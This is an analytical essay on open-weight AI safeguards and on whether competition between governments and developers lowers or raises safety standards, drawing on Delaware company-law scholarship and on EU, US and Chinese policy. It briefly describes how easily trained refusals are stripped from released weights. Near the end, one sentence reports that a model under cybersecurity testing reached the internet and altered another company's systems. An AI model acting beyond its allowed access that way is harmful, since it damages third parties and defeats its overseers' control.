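# Do safety standards for open-weight AI models race downward or ratchet upward?

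## Open-weight models, their safeguards and two kinds of competition

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds to an input. Developers usually publish them without the training data or the full training code, so a downloader can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open-source" for this reason. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Hedlin also cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven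 months in cyber capabilities.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to decide how many safeguards to use. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to make a model less useful for serious harm, from filtering the training data to testing before release. Rivals, customers, courts and governments all influence that decision, and scholars of regulation have two well-known, opposing ideas about whether such pressure lowers or raises standards. In the Delaware effect, named after the US state where most large companies incorporate, jurisdictions lower their legal standards to compete for firms that can move. In the California effect, a strict jurisdiction's standards spread because firms want to sell there. Whether either idea fits open-weight models depends a good deal on what a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

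### What publication changes

People use a closed model through servers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, patch faults or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights and more than three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing gpt-oss, every existing copy would still work.

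Monitoring goes too. A copy on a private computer sends nothing back, so the developer does not learn who runs the model or for what. Updating becomes a matter of persuasion, since a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional: a developer can open a closed model at any time and can never close an open one. (Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, so it comes partly from a company that publishes weights itself.)

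Many users want this absence of control. It lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, researchers study the model's internals, and communities adapt the model to languages that the big developers neglect.

### Which safeguards survive a download

A safeguard is durable if it still works, at least in part, after someone modifies the downloaded weights. Most familiar safeguards are not durable.

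| Safeguard | What it involves | What is left after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Removing dangerous material before the model can learn from it | Most of the effect, on the usual view, though researchers dispute how much |
| Trained refusals | Teaching the model to decline harmful requests | Present in the copy, but not durable |
| Resistance to modification | Training the model so that later changes take more effort | Some added effort, usually less than the inventors report |
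| Testing before release | Measuring what the model could do, including in hostile hands | Nothing in the weights; the results only inform the decision to publish |
| Staged release | Giving vetted users access first | Nothing, once the weights are public |
| Licence terms | Forbidding certain uses | A legal claim that is hard to enforce |
| Filters run by a host | Screening requests and answers on the host's servers | Nothing, for anyone running a private copy |

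Anyone who holds the weights can remove trained refusals, with little expertise or money. Filtering the training data should be more durable, because nobody can make a model recall what it never learned. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors, rate the curation and filtering of training data as the hardest safeguard to remove at present. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering pipeline that used less than 1% as much computing power as the training run, though it discarded many harmless documents. Leaving out a whole field of science seems to work, but leaving out toxic language does not give durable protection, and it is not yet known whether a developer can remove offensive hacking skills and keep defensive ones. Filtering also limits only what a model knows, so the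 model can still use information that someone gives it.

Filtering is already the usual safeguard for open biological models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which measures the safeguard by the computing power needed to restore the missing ability. That seems the right kind of measure, since no known safeguard is absolute. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use a similar one, the amount of further training text a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered model. They filtered out a subject and also had the model suppress it during initial training. In a model with one billion parameters, catching up then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. That model is tiny by current standards, and the subject was ordinary medical literature, so the figure may not carry over to a frontier model. Rosati,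 Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examine one well-known filtered model and argue that much of filtering's measured durability reflects how the tests were set up.

Methods for making a finished model resist change have a poorer record. Their developers often report that a model withstands thousands of hostile training examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best method has withstood only several hundred training steps when attacked by outsiders.

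The other measures in the table protect the public only until release, or only where someone still controls the user's access to the model. Testing helps only as far as the developer is willing to hold back a model that does badly. Staged release provides time before the full weights are public. Z.AI, for example, let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the full weights last. On licences, Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models allegedly served Chinese military purposes.

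A host is a company that stores weights for download, as Hugging Face does, or runs an open-weight model for customers. A host that runs the model can screen and monitor its use much as a closed developer can. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main means of control remaining after release. But these controls affect only people who go through a host, and use restrictions are often lost when somebody uploads a modified copy.

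### Governments compete over rules, developers over models

The question of whether safeguards race down or ratchet up runs together two competitions with different players.

In regulatory competition, governments set rules to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere. Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, lays out the standard model of a race to the bottom. A country lowers a standard to attract capital or skilled people. Its neighbours lose business and revenue, so they lower theirs too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each government does better by lowering its standard, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had agreed on a common level. In the opposite model, a large market raises its standard, and other countries raise theirs to keep access to it.

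Developers compete with one another for users, reputation and a head start, and they choose how much filtering, testing and delay to accept. This competition can change safeguards without any change in the law. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for additional safety testing. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* This is a clear difference in standards but not yet a race, because nothing in the episode shows that either Chinese company tested less because of OpenAI, or that OpenAI tested less afterwards because of them.

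The two competitions affect each other, since a law sets a minimum for the developers it reaches and developers lobby over the law. But they can push standards in opposite directions. A government might drop a testing requirement to keep developers from moving abroad, while those developers test more because their corporate customers insist on it. Or it might tighten a rule that developers then ignore.

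Model weights also differ from the factories in the textbook model. A factory that moves to a lax jurisdiction takes its jobs and much of its pollution with it. Published weights are available nearly everywhere on the day they are released, so a lax rule in one country exposes people in other countries to the risks too.

### Law, promise and practice

"Standards fell" can mean that a legislature weakened a legal standard, that a company withdrew a voluntary one, or that a developer did less before a particular release than before the previous one. Any of these can happen without the others, and often does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are documents describing how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few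 jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. On paper, then, standards rose in 2025. Yet Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing any assessment of them against its own framework. The framework did not commit the company to publishing one.

Some instruments fall between the categories. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act, which is law. Weak enforcement can also lower a legal standard in practice. Radaelli warns that administrations can differ greatly in how they apply similar legal texts.

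Practice matters most for safety and is the hardest of the three to observe. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned some safety-related selection of data, one described tests of a deliberately modified model, and none mentioned training a model to resist modification or releasing it in stages. They note that a developer may have done safety work that its report omits, so even a thorough survey of reports measures disclosure more directly than conduct.

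### Four possible outcomes

In a downward race, each party lowers its standard because others have lowered theirs or are expected to. To show that this has happened, an observer needs evidence that one party lowered its standard first and its rivals followed, and some sign that the earlier cut caused the later ones, such as a public justification or an internal document. A general decline is not enough, because developers might all drop a safeguard in the same year after discovering that it does not work.

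In an upward ratchet, one party's higher standard leads others to raise theirs, and the rise is hard to reverse. To identify one, an observer needs evidence that others followed and that the higher standards lasted after the original pressure had gone. Parallel increases can mislead in the same way as parallel cuts. Bengio and colleagues note in the same international report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies seem at least as likely to have been responding to a shared concern as following one company's lead. Governments also copy each other without competing. In a large study that Radaelli cites, John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos found that copying was the most important mechanism in the spread of business regulation around the world.

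Reluctance to tighten standards is easier to overlook because no standard falls. Governments or developers fear falling behind competitors, so they leave their requirements unchanged while models become more capable. The evidence would be postponed bills, abandoned drafts and shelved safety plans, with competitors named as the reason. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model does with its safeguards intact and what it can do without them widens as models grow. An unchanged standard therefore covers less of the danger each year.

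The last possibility is that some developers or countries keep high standards and others keep low ones for years, even though they compete for the same users. Radaelli finds such inertia common. In the research he reviews, markets and governments change less readily than models of races assume, and domestic institutions often explain more than foreign competition does.

Radaelli would prefer to drop the words "top" and "bottom" because people disagree about which is which. The objection is a strong one for open-weight models, since someone who believes that public scrutiny makes models safer will see a rule that delays publication as lowering the standard. Calling a standard "higher" when it makes serious misuse harder at least settles what the word means, but it doesn't settle whether a higher standard is worth the loss of openness.

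### The average and the floor

Safeguards can improve across most of an industry without making the public safer from deliberate misuse, because somebody planning serious harm will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. The safety floor is the level of safeguarding of the least safeguarded model available at a given capability. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, each with safeguards rated 4 out of 10. If nine improve to 7 and one drops to 2, the average rises from 4 to 6.5, but the floor falls from 4 to 2. If that one developer then improves to 4 while the other nine slip to 5, the average falls to 4.9, but the floor rises back to 4.

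The laggard need not be a developer. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model by skill and resources, and observe that a professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. Petropoulos and colleagues report that thousands of these stripped variants are already on Hugging Face. A safeguard that is not durable can therefore raise the average but do very little for the floor. It is still worth having because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated abusers, and for those harms the average is the better guide.

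Since nobody can recall copies of a released model, the safety floor at a given level of capability mostly stays the same or falls. A well-protected model does not displace an equally capable but badly protected one that came out a year earlier. How much harm one more release adds, its marginal risk, is a separate question. Developers have a real chance to raise the floor only at the next level of capability, before anyone has published a model there, and only if everyone who reaches that level uses safeguards that last. The problem is somewhat limited by the substantial computing power and expertise needed to run and modify the largest models. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated, for now, among well-resourced actors.

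## The Delaware effect: when governments compete by lowering standards

The best-known argument that competition between governments lowers standards is about American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law then governs its internal affairs, chiefly the dealings between its directors and shareholders. Kahan (2023) notes in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* that scholars in other fields treat this arrangement as the model case of regulatory competition. Specialists in company law are much less sure that it lowers standards, and some doubt that the states compete at all.

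### Cary's argument and Winter's reply

William Cary, a law professor at Columbia and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets, made the argument in 1974. Loewenstein (2000), in *Delaware as Demon*, reviews it a quarter of a century later. It comes down to four premises:

1. A company can change its legal home cheaply. The board and the shareholders have to approve, but no factory, office or worker has to go anywhere.
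2. Managers make the choice. They decide where to incorporate at the start and whether to reincorporate later.
3. States want the business. Corporation services brought Delaware about a quarter of its revenue, and 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973 had incorporated there.
4. Managers' interests conflict with shareholders' interests, so a state that courts managers has to give shareholders less protection.

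Cary concluded that Delaware's legislature and courts would favour managers, and that Delaware would adjust its law whenever another state offered managers something better. The states would then keep lowering their standards to match one another. His main evidence was a series of Delaware court decisions, which he thought less even-handed than federal ones. He also noted that Delaware let companies cover their directors' and officers' legal costs more generously than New York did. He proposed federal minimum standards that no state could undercut.

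Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a federal judge, replied in 1977. He agreed that states compete but denied that shareholders lose by it. He argued that investors can find out which state's law governs a company and will pay less for its shares if that law lets managers take advantage of them. The company then pays more for capital than its competitors, which cuts its profits and lowers its share price further. A low share price makes a takeover more likely, because a buyer can move the company to a state with better law and profit from the rise in value. Managers who foresee this will choose a state whose law investors like, and states that want incorporations will offer such law.

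Winter's reply works only if the people harmed by a bad law can withhold something, as shareholders can by refusing to pay full price for shares. But most people whom a misused AI model might harm own no shares in its developer, and investors will value the company less only for harm that ends up costing it money. So even if Winter is right about company law, we should not expect capital markets alone to maintain safeguards.

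### What the share prices prove

Winter's side soon had statistical evidence. Some researchers found that Delaware companies were worth more than companies incorporated elsewhere, and others found that share prices rose when a company reincorporated in Delaware. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, reviewed these studies and thought they proved very little. The gap in value fluctuated over time and had disappeared in the latest figures. Companies that choose Delaware also differ from those that stay incorporated in their home state, and a company may reincorporate when something else is raising its share price, such as a higher chance of a takeover.

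Bebchuk and colleagues think incorporating in Delaware probably does add a little value, but they point out that this is compatible with a downward race. If every state that wants incorporations has tilted its law towards managers, Delaware can still be the best of those states because its legal system is well developed and its law is widely known. Comparing Delaware companies with Ohio ones can't show whether competition has made the law worse, because that depends on what state law would be without the competition.

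They also cite newer research on where companies choose to incorporate. States with many statutes protecting managers from hostile takeovers did better in the market for incorporations, as Cary would have predicted. *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2015) came closer to Winter's view. It used data on incorporation decisions from 1995 to 2013 and found that most firms disliked antitakeover statutes and rules that shield officers from liability. Yet Nevada, whose law strongly protects managers, had gained a sizeable share of the market.

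Kahan thinks the two camps are closer than they sound. Probably nobody ever believed that managers had taken everything, and leading members of Winter's camp accept that managers regularly choose rules that protect them from takeovers but harm the firm. The key question is who controls the decision to reincorporate. *Race to the Top or Bottom?*, by Fluck and Mayer, presents a formal model in which legal systems run to the bottom when managers control that decision, but different systems coexist when shareholders have at least some control. Kahan adds that pension funds and mutual funds now hold large stakes and can hire advisers, so he doubts that they often approve moves that reduce a company's value. He is less confident about companies whose managers are also large shareholders.

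### Whether states compete at all

Cary and Winter both assumed that states compete. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, checked what the states stood to gain. They calculated the annual tax each state would collect from a hypothetical public company with 100 million authorised shares, $600 million of assets and no business in the state where it incorporates. Delaware would collect $150,000, Georgia $5,000, Nevada $85 and Texas nothing.

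If Georgia attracted 2,000 public companies, a fifth of the market and fifteen times its share at the time, it would still gain less than $9 million a year. Nevada, by many accounts Delaware's leading competitor, had about 200 public companies with headquarters elsewhere, and their annual report fees brought in at most $17,000 in total. A state trying to make money from incorporations would be unlikely to set its taxes this way.

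Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002), in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk*, report that Delaware collected about $600 million in 2001 from franchise tax, the yearly charge for being incorporated there, or roughly $3,000 for every household of four. Among listed companies that incorporated outside their home state, about 85% had chosen Delaware. It had about 3,744 of these companies, and every other state had fewer than 180.

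Other small states would presumably like some of that money. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that these states don't compete because they expect to fail. Delaware offers a specialised business court, a large stock of precedents and a law that lawyers everywhere already know. Charging less would not attract many companies, because the franchise tax never exceeded $150,000 per company. Delaware could also copy a rival's better rules before many companies had moved. Kahan and Kamar accept that such barriers exist but put more weight on politics, because profit from company charters is rarely among the political goals of the people who run state governments.

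Governments may compete for more than tax revenue. In *Corporate Charter Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Lynn LoPucki, who still holds that competition lowers standards, argues that only a few states compete for fees, while most loosen their company law to show that they are friendly to business in general. This motive is harder to measure than tax revenue, and it could also apply to AI rules.

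Lax law does not prove that states are racing to lower standards. Kahan and Kamar conclude that states that do not compete favour managers more than they would if they competed, because local politics shapes their law instead. The pressure on Delaware may also come mostly from outside the states. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that its chief competitor is the federal government, which takes over an issue when it is big enough, or threatens to. The history fits this fairly well. State law protected shareholders only modestly less at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, while federal requirements adopted since the 1930s added a good deal of protection.

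### Two conditions for a race

The same doubts arise well beyond company law. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. A regulatory race, they argue, requires two things at once:

- Firms migrate across borders because of differences in the costs and benefits of regulation.
- Governments set their rules with the aim of influencing that migration.

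They find that both conditions rarely hold together. Either can easily hold without the other. Firms may move for cheaper labour or better transport, in which case a government that loosens its rules loses their benefits and gains no business. Or firms may move because of the rules, but the government keeps them because its voters care more about clean air than about the lost business.

Carruthers and Lamoreaux find that, far more often, political pressure inside each jurisdiction leaves the rules different from place to place. The result resembles what economists call Tiebout sorting, in which people and firms settle wherever the rules suit them. When rules do converge, it is usually because governments agreed to harmonise them or copied one another. Romano (2014) notes in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* that no other federal system has produced anything like Delaware.

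Magnuson (2020) argues in *The Race to the Middle* that copying is a powerful force in its own right, because states gain by adopting rules that many other states already have. They can see how a common rule has worked out, companies find it familiar, it fits with other states' systems, and the federal government is less likely to step in. Magnuson thinks these pressures keep standards from collapsing but also lead states to experiment less. A mediocre rule that many states have adopted can crowd out a better one that only a few have tried.

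A regulator who worries that strict AI rules will drive developers away needs evidence that developers would actually leave and that governments relax rules to keep them. A developer's threat to leave is weak evidence that it would go. A government that relaxes a rule may be yielding to voters or lobbyists who would have wanted the change even if no company could move.

### The departures from Delaware since 2024

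Events since 2024 have tested the theory again. That year Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and Musk advised people never to incorporate in the state. Tesla reincorporated in Texas that June. Other companies also left Delaware, and the press began calling the departures "DExit".

Delaware responded with Senate Bill 21. *Should Corporate Law Go Private?* (Lund and Talley, 2025) describes how lawyers drafted it over a weekend in February 2025 at a law firm representing both Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in shareholder litigation. The drafters bypassed the bar association's council, which normally prepares changes to company law. The bill gave controlling shareholders safer ways to make deals with their own companies, including protections that Delaware's courts had repeatedly rejected, and it narrowed investors' right to inspect company records.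 Its supporters said that only prompt and drastic action would restore predictability and protect the state's tax revenue. The legislature passed it by the end of March.

Texas and Nevada changed their own laws in May. *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026) describes the main provisions. Texas codified the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to decisions that directors make in good faith, and allowed companies to require a minimum shareholding before an investor can sue on the company's behalf. Nevada narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders, so that they need only refrain from using undue influence to make a director or officer breach a duty. Both states let companies give up jury trials in internal disputes.

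On February 27, 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to SB 21. Opponents had argued that the legislature was taking powers that belong to the Court of Chancery. Companies could now rely on the new rules, so departures should have slowed if legal uncertainty had been the main reason for leaving.

So far they have not. Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends* tracks companies worth at least $250 million. From January 2024 to July 1, 2026, 33 left Delaware and five moved in. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, including Dell, worth $258 billion. Most of them completed the move after the ruling, although some had probably started planning before it.

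The companies that have left still amount to only about 1% of the 3,579 listed companies of that size with headquarters in the United States in mid-2026. Delaware also continues to attract companies going public. Its share of them was above 80% from 2022 to 2024, fell to 77% in 2025 and recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. Measured by market value, its share in those six months was only 7%, because SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, chose Texas. Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* gives a much lower share for 2025, 62%, based on a different sample. (Foley & Lardner is a law firm, and several of its partners worked on the Texas statute.) But the firm also reports that the number of new companies and other entities formed in Delaware rose in 2025, and that private companies, which continue to choose Delaware, supply about two-thirds of its franchise revenue.

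The departures fit Fluck and Mayer's model fairly well. According to Foley & Lardner, about 49 listed Delaware companies proposed leaving between January 2024 and March 2026, and most of them had a founder in charge or a controlling shareholder. Michael Dell, for instance, holds 78% of the votes at Dell. Companies with neither have also begun to leave. FirstCash and ArcBest, whose largest voting shareholder is the fund manager BlackRock, left for Texas in 2026 with 54% and 63% support. A similar proposal at Archer Aviation failed with only 31%. Chekroun and colleagues expect widely held companies to stay in Delaware for its courts and companies with a dominant shareholder to go to Nevada or Texas.

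This looks like one of the rare cases that meet both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions. Some companies moved because of the law, and Delaware changed its law to keep them. SB 21 clearly gave investors fewer ways to challenge the people who control their companies, and protecting investors from those people was the standard Cary cared about. People still disagree about whether the standard fell, since SB 21's supporters think it removed wasteful litigation.

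The episode does not fit Cary's theory neatly. Delaware acted when the evidence of an exodus was still thin. Lund and Talley attribute much of the reforms' content to interest-group politics and judge that the reforms failed to improve the state's competitive position. One reason may be that companies were leaving over issues SB 21 did not address. Foley & Lardner point to the cost of lawsuits and to the franchise tax, which AMC Networks and Madison Square Garden Entertainment both cited when they left for Nevada. The lesson for AI policy is that fear of departures can lead a government to loosen a rule before many firms have left, and that loosening it may not keep them.

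### Rules of incorporation and rules of sale

Unlike most regulation, company law follows the place of incorporation. When Tesla reincorporated in Texas, it changed the law that governs disputes between its directors and shareholders, but the safety rules for the cars it sells in California stayed the same because product rules follow the place of sale. As Loewenstein points out, states protect investors, creditors and the general public mostly through other laws, such as those on securities, commerce and the environment, which a company cannot escape just by reincorporating elsewhere.

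Most proposals to regulate AI models aim to protect the public, so they resemble product or environmental rules much more than company law. But a government can choose what its rule applies to, and that choice largely determines how easily a developer can escape it.

| What the rule attaches to | How a developer could escape | What escaping would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is incorporated | Reincorporate elsewhere | Legal fees and a shareholder vote |
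| Where its staff or data centres are | Move them, or train the next model abroad | A great deal for an established laboratory, less for a new project |
| Where it uploads the weights | Have an affiliate abroad upload them | Very little, unless the rule covers affiliates |
| Where people obtain or use the model | Stop supplying the territory | The business there |

A Delaware effect requires that firms can leave easily and that the government wants them to stay. Georgia had little reason to weaken its company law for the $5,000 a year in Kahan and Kamar's calculation, but a large AI laboratory brings highly paid jobs, tax revenue and data centres. Loewenstein observes that every state except Delaware has far more to gain from a company's operations than from its charter. A rule tied to where a company operates is therefore harder to escape than company law, but a government has much more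 to lose if a company does escape it. Even a doubtful threat to leave might win an exemption for open-weight models.

Rules are most likely to produce a Delaware effect when they bind only the developers based in a territory and leave foreign rivals free to serve the same users. Examples would be a requirement that companies headquartered in the country test every model before release, or a licence requirement for large training runs in domestic data centres. Either rule would put local developers at a disadvantage that they could escape by moving abroad, and they could still supply their old customers from there.

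A market-access rule, which covers everyone who supplies a model in the territory, removes that reward. A developer that moved its head office would still have to comply or give up its customers there, and the theory of trading up starts from this choice. Such a rule is hard to enforce for open-weight models, because people in the territory may be able to download the weights even if the developer has officially withdrawn. If they can, the developer loses very little by leaving, and a market-access rule becomes almost as easy to escape as one based on where a company is incorporated.

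## Have governments loosened rules to keep open-weight developers?

Several governments treat open-weight models more leniently than closed ones, and developers and their allies have often warned that strict rules would send AI work abroad. This leniency is a Delaware effect only if the warnings caused it and left the rule weaker than it would otherwise have been. Whether a rule counts as weaker also depends on what it is compared with. A new law with an exemption can be more lenient than an earlier draft, or than the rule for closed models, and still be stricter than the law it replaced.

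Warnings about falling behind are more common than threats to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a state cuts or postpones safety rules so that its developers can outpace a rival, and expects to deal with the consequences after it has won. This mechanism differs from Cary's because no company has to move, though the result may be similar. Abiri thinks the policy is a bad one, partly because leads in AI don't last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This objection is weaker against supporters of open weights, because they usually want a lead in users rather than in capability.

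### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights and basic facts about its design and use.

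None of these four duties requires a developer to make a model safer. The Act requires adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity only for models with systemic risk, and open models in that class get no exemption. Its rules for other general-purpose models don't require safety testing, whether the model is open or closed. The exemption therefore spares open developers some paperwork and probably has little effect on their safeguards.

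The Act's threshold for systemic risk matters more. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters active for each token (a short piece of text) times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but until it does, an efficient developer can publish a very capable model without having to run any of these tests.

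Companies pressed for leniency while the EU was writing the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties specific to general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make developers of all foundation models, including open ones, test for foreseeable risks and reduce them. Later that month more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that innovative companies would move abroad. In November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had lobbied for lighter treatment. After the final deal, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

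This is fairly good evidence that fear of falling behind influenced the law. The Act is weaker than Parliament's text because it dropped the safety duties for models below the systemic-risk limit. But it dropped them for closed models too, and it is still stricter than the previous law, which had no such duties.

The EU has not obviously widened the exemption since. In July 2025 the Commission interpreted it narrowly, so a licence that forbids commercial use or requires very large companies to seek separate permission does not qualify. In November 2025 it proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, largely in the name of competitiveness. They would delay the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but would not change the open-source exemption or the systemic-risk limit. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026,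 as planned.

### Two American rules that never took effect

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but published weights were exempt. The Commerce Department said that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption also followed precedent, since American export law generally doesn't restrict published technology.

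The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. Guarding a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model, but the exemption would have let the most permissive developer set the level of control for the rest.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials said the rule would stifle innovation and harm relations with dozens of countries. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had fought the rule's limits on chip sales. The government abandoned the whole rule, including its control on closed weights, after warnings about competitiveness. Open-weight developers were very unlikely to be the reason, because the rule had never restricted publishing weights.

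California's SB 1047 is closer to the textbook case, since its opponents openly warned that it would drive people out of the state. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, undergo audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, whether or not they published the weights. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Meta also opposed the bill, and many critics feared that developers would stop publishing weights if they could be held responsible for what others did with them.

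Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that moving would achieve nothing because it would apply to any company doing business in California. He still softened the bill that month. One amendment exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning another developer's model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Earlier that month he had spoken of a chilling effect on open source, and his veto message noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. His stated objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, and so ignored smaller ones used in risky settings. Both concerns may have been sincere. The veto did not weaken any existing standard, and a year later Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to be more transparent. The veto looks like reluctance to tighten a standard, and it shows that a warning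 about departures can influence a decision even when developers could not easily escape the bill by moving.

### The 2026 review and the campaign before it

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for new models and disclosed very little about it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or other intervention. If so, the review puts considerable pressure on developers of closed models to submit to testing but none on developers of open ones.

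Before this became known, some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, led a campaign to defend open models. More than 200 companies and organisations also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 and hosted by Microsoft. The signatories include Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

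That phrase is the closest the letter comes to a threat, and no signatory promises to leave. Many of the signatories are software companies, cloud providers and investors that rely on other people's models, so they stood to lose a cheap supply of models rather than the freedom to publish their own. They don't ask for an exemption from testing, and they say openness makes rigorous evaluation possible.

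MacCarthy infers that the exclusion stemmed partly from the industry campaign, which is plausible, but no official statement or internal document confirms it. He also thinks the campaign went too far, since good arguments against banning open models are not arguments against reviewing them. If he is right about the cause, this was mostly ordinary lobbying, like the interest-group politics that Lund and Talley saw behind Delaware's reforms. The prospect of developers moving abroad may have mattered very little. The exclusion also did not weaken an existing rule, because the review was new.

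The reported exclusion would still take Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 out of the review because Meta plans to publish its weights, even though publication is the one step Meta could not undo. During cybersecurity testing, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems.

A common defence of the exclusion is that testing open models is pointless, since anyone can remove their safeguards afterwards. But reviewers can test a model with its safeguards removed before anyone publishes it. MacCarthy replies instead that people can remove closed models' safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This seems a weaker reply, because a closed developer can at least watch for such attempts.

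MacCarthy also argues that exempting open models gives up diplomatic leverage, because China would have more reason to cooperate on AI risks if every model had to meet American safety requirements before entering the US market.

### China's draft export catalogue

China is home to most of the leading open-weight developers, so it has more to lose than other countries from strict rules on them. Yet on October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies either can't export or need a licence to export. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds some further entries.

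The proposed prohibitions include:

- AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code
- large models trained on what China calls its "core data" and then offered as a service
- AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work

The proposed restrictions include:

- large models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or with at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export
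- advanced agent systems, with thresholds of 20 steps in breaking down a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools
- AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities
- the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced chip packaging, and the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerator cards
- AI information processing and voiceprint recognition

The ranking test could place controls on a small, cheap model that performs very well, then lift them a few months later when other models overtake it.

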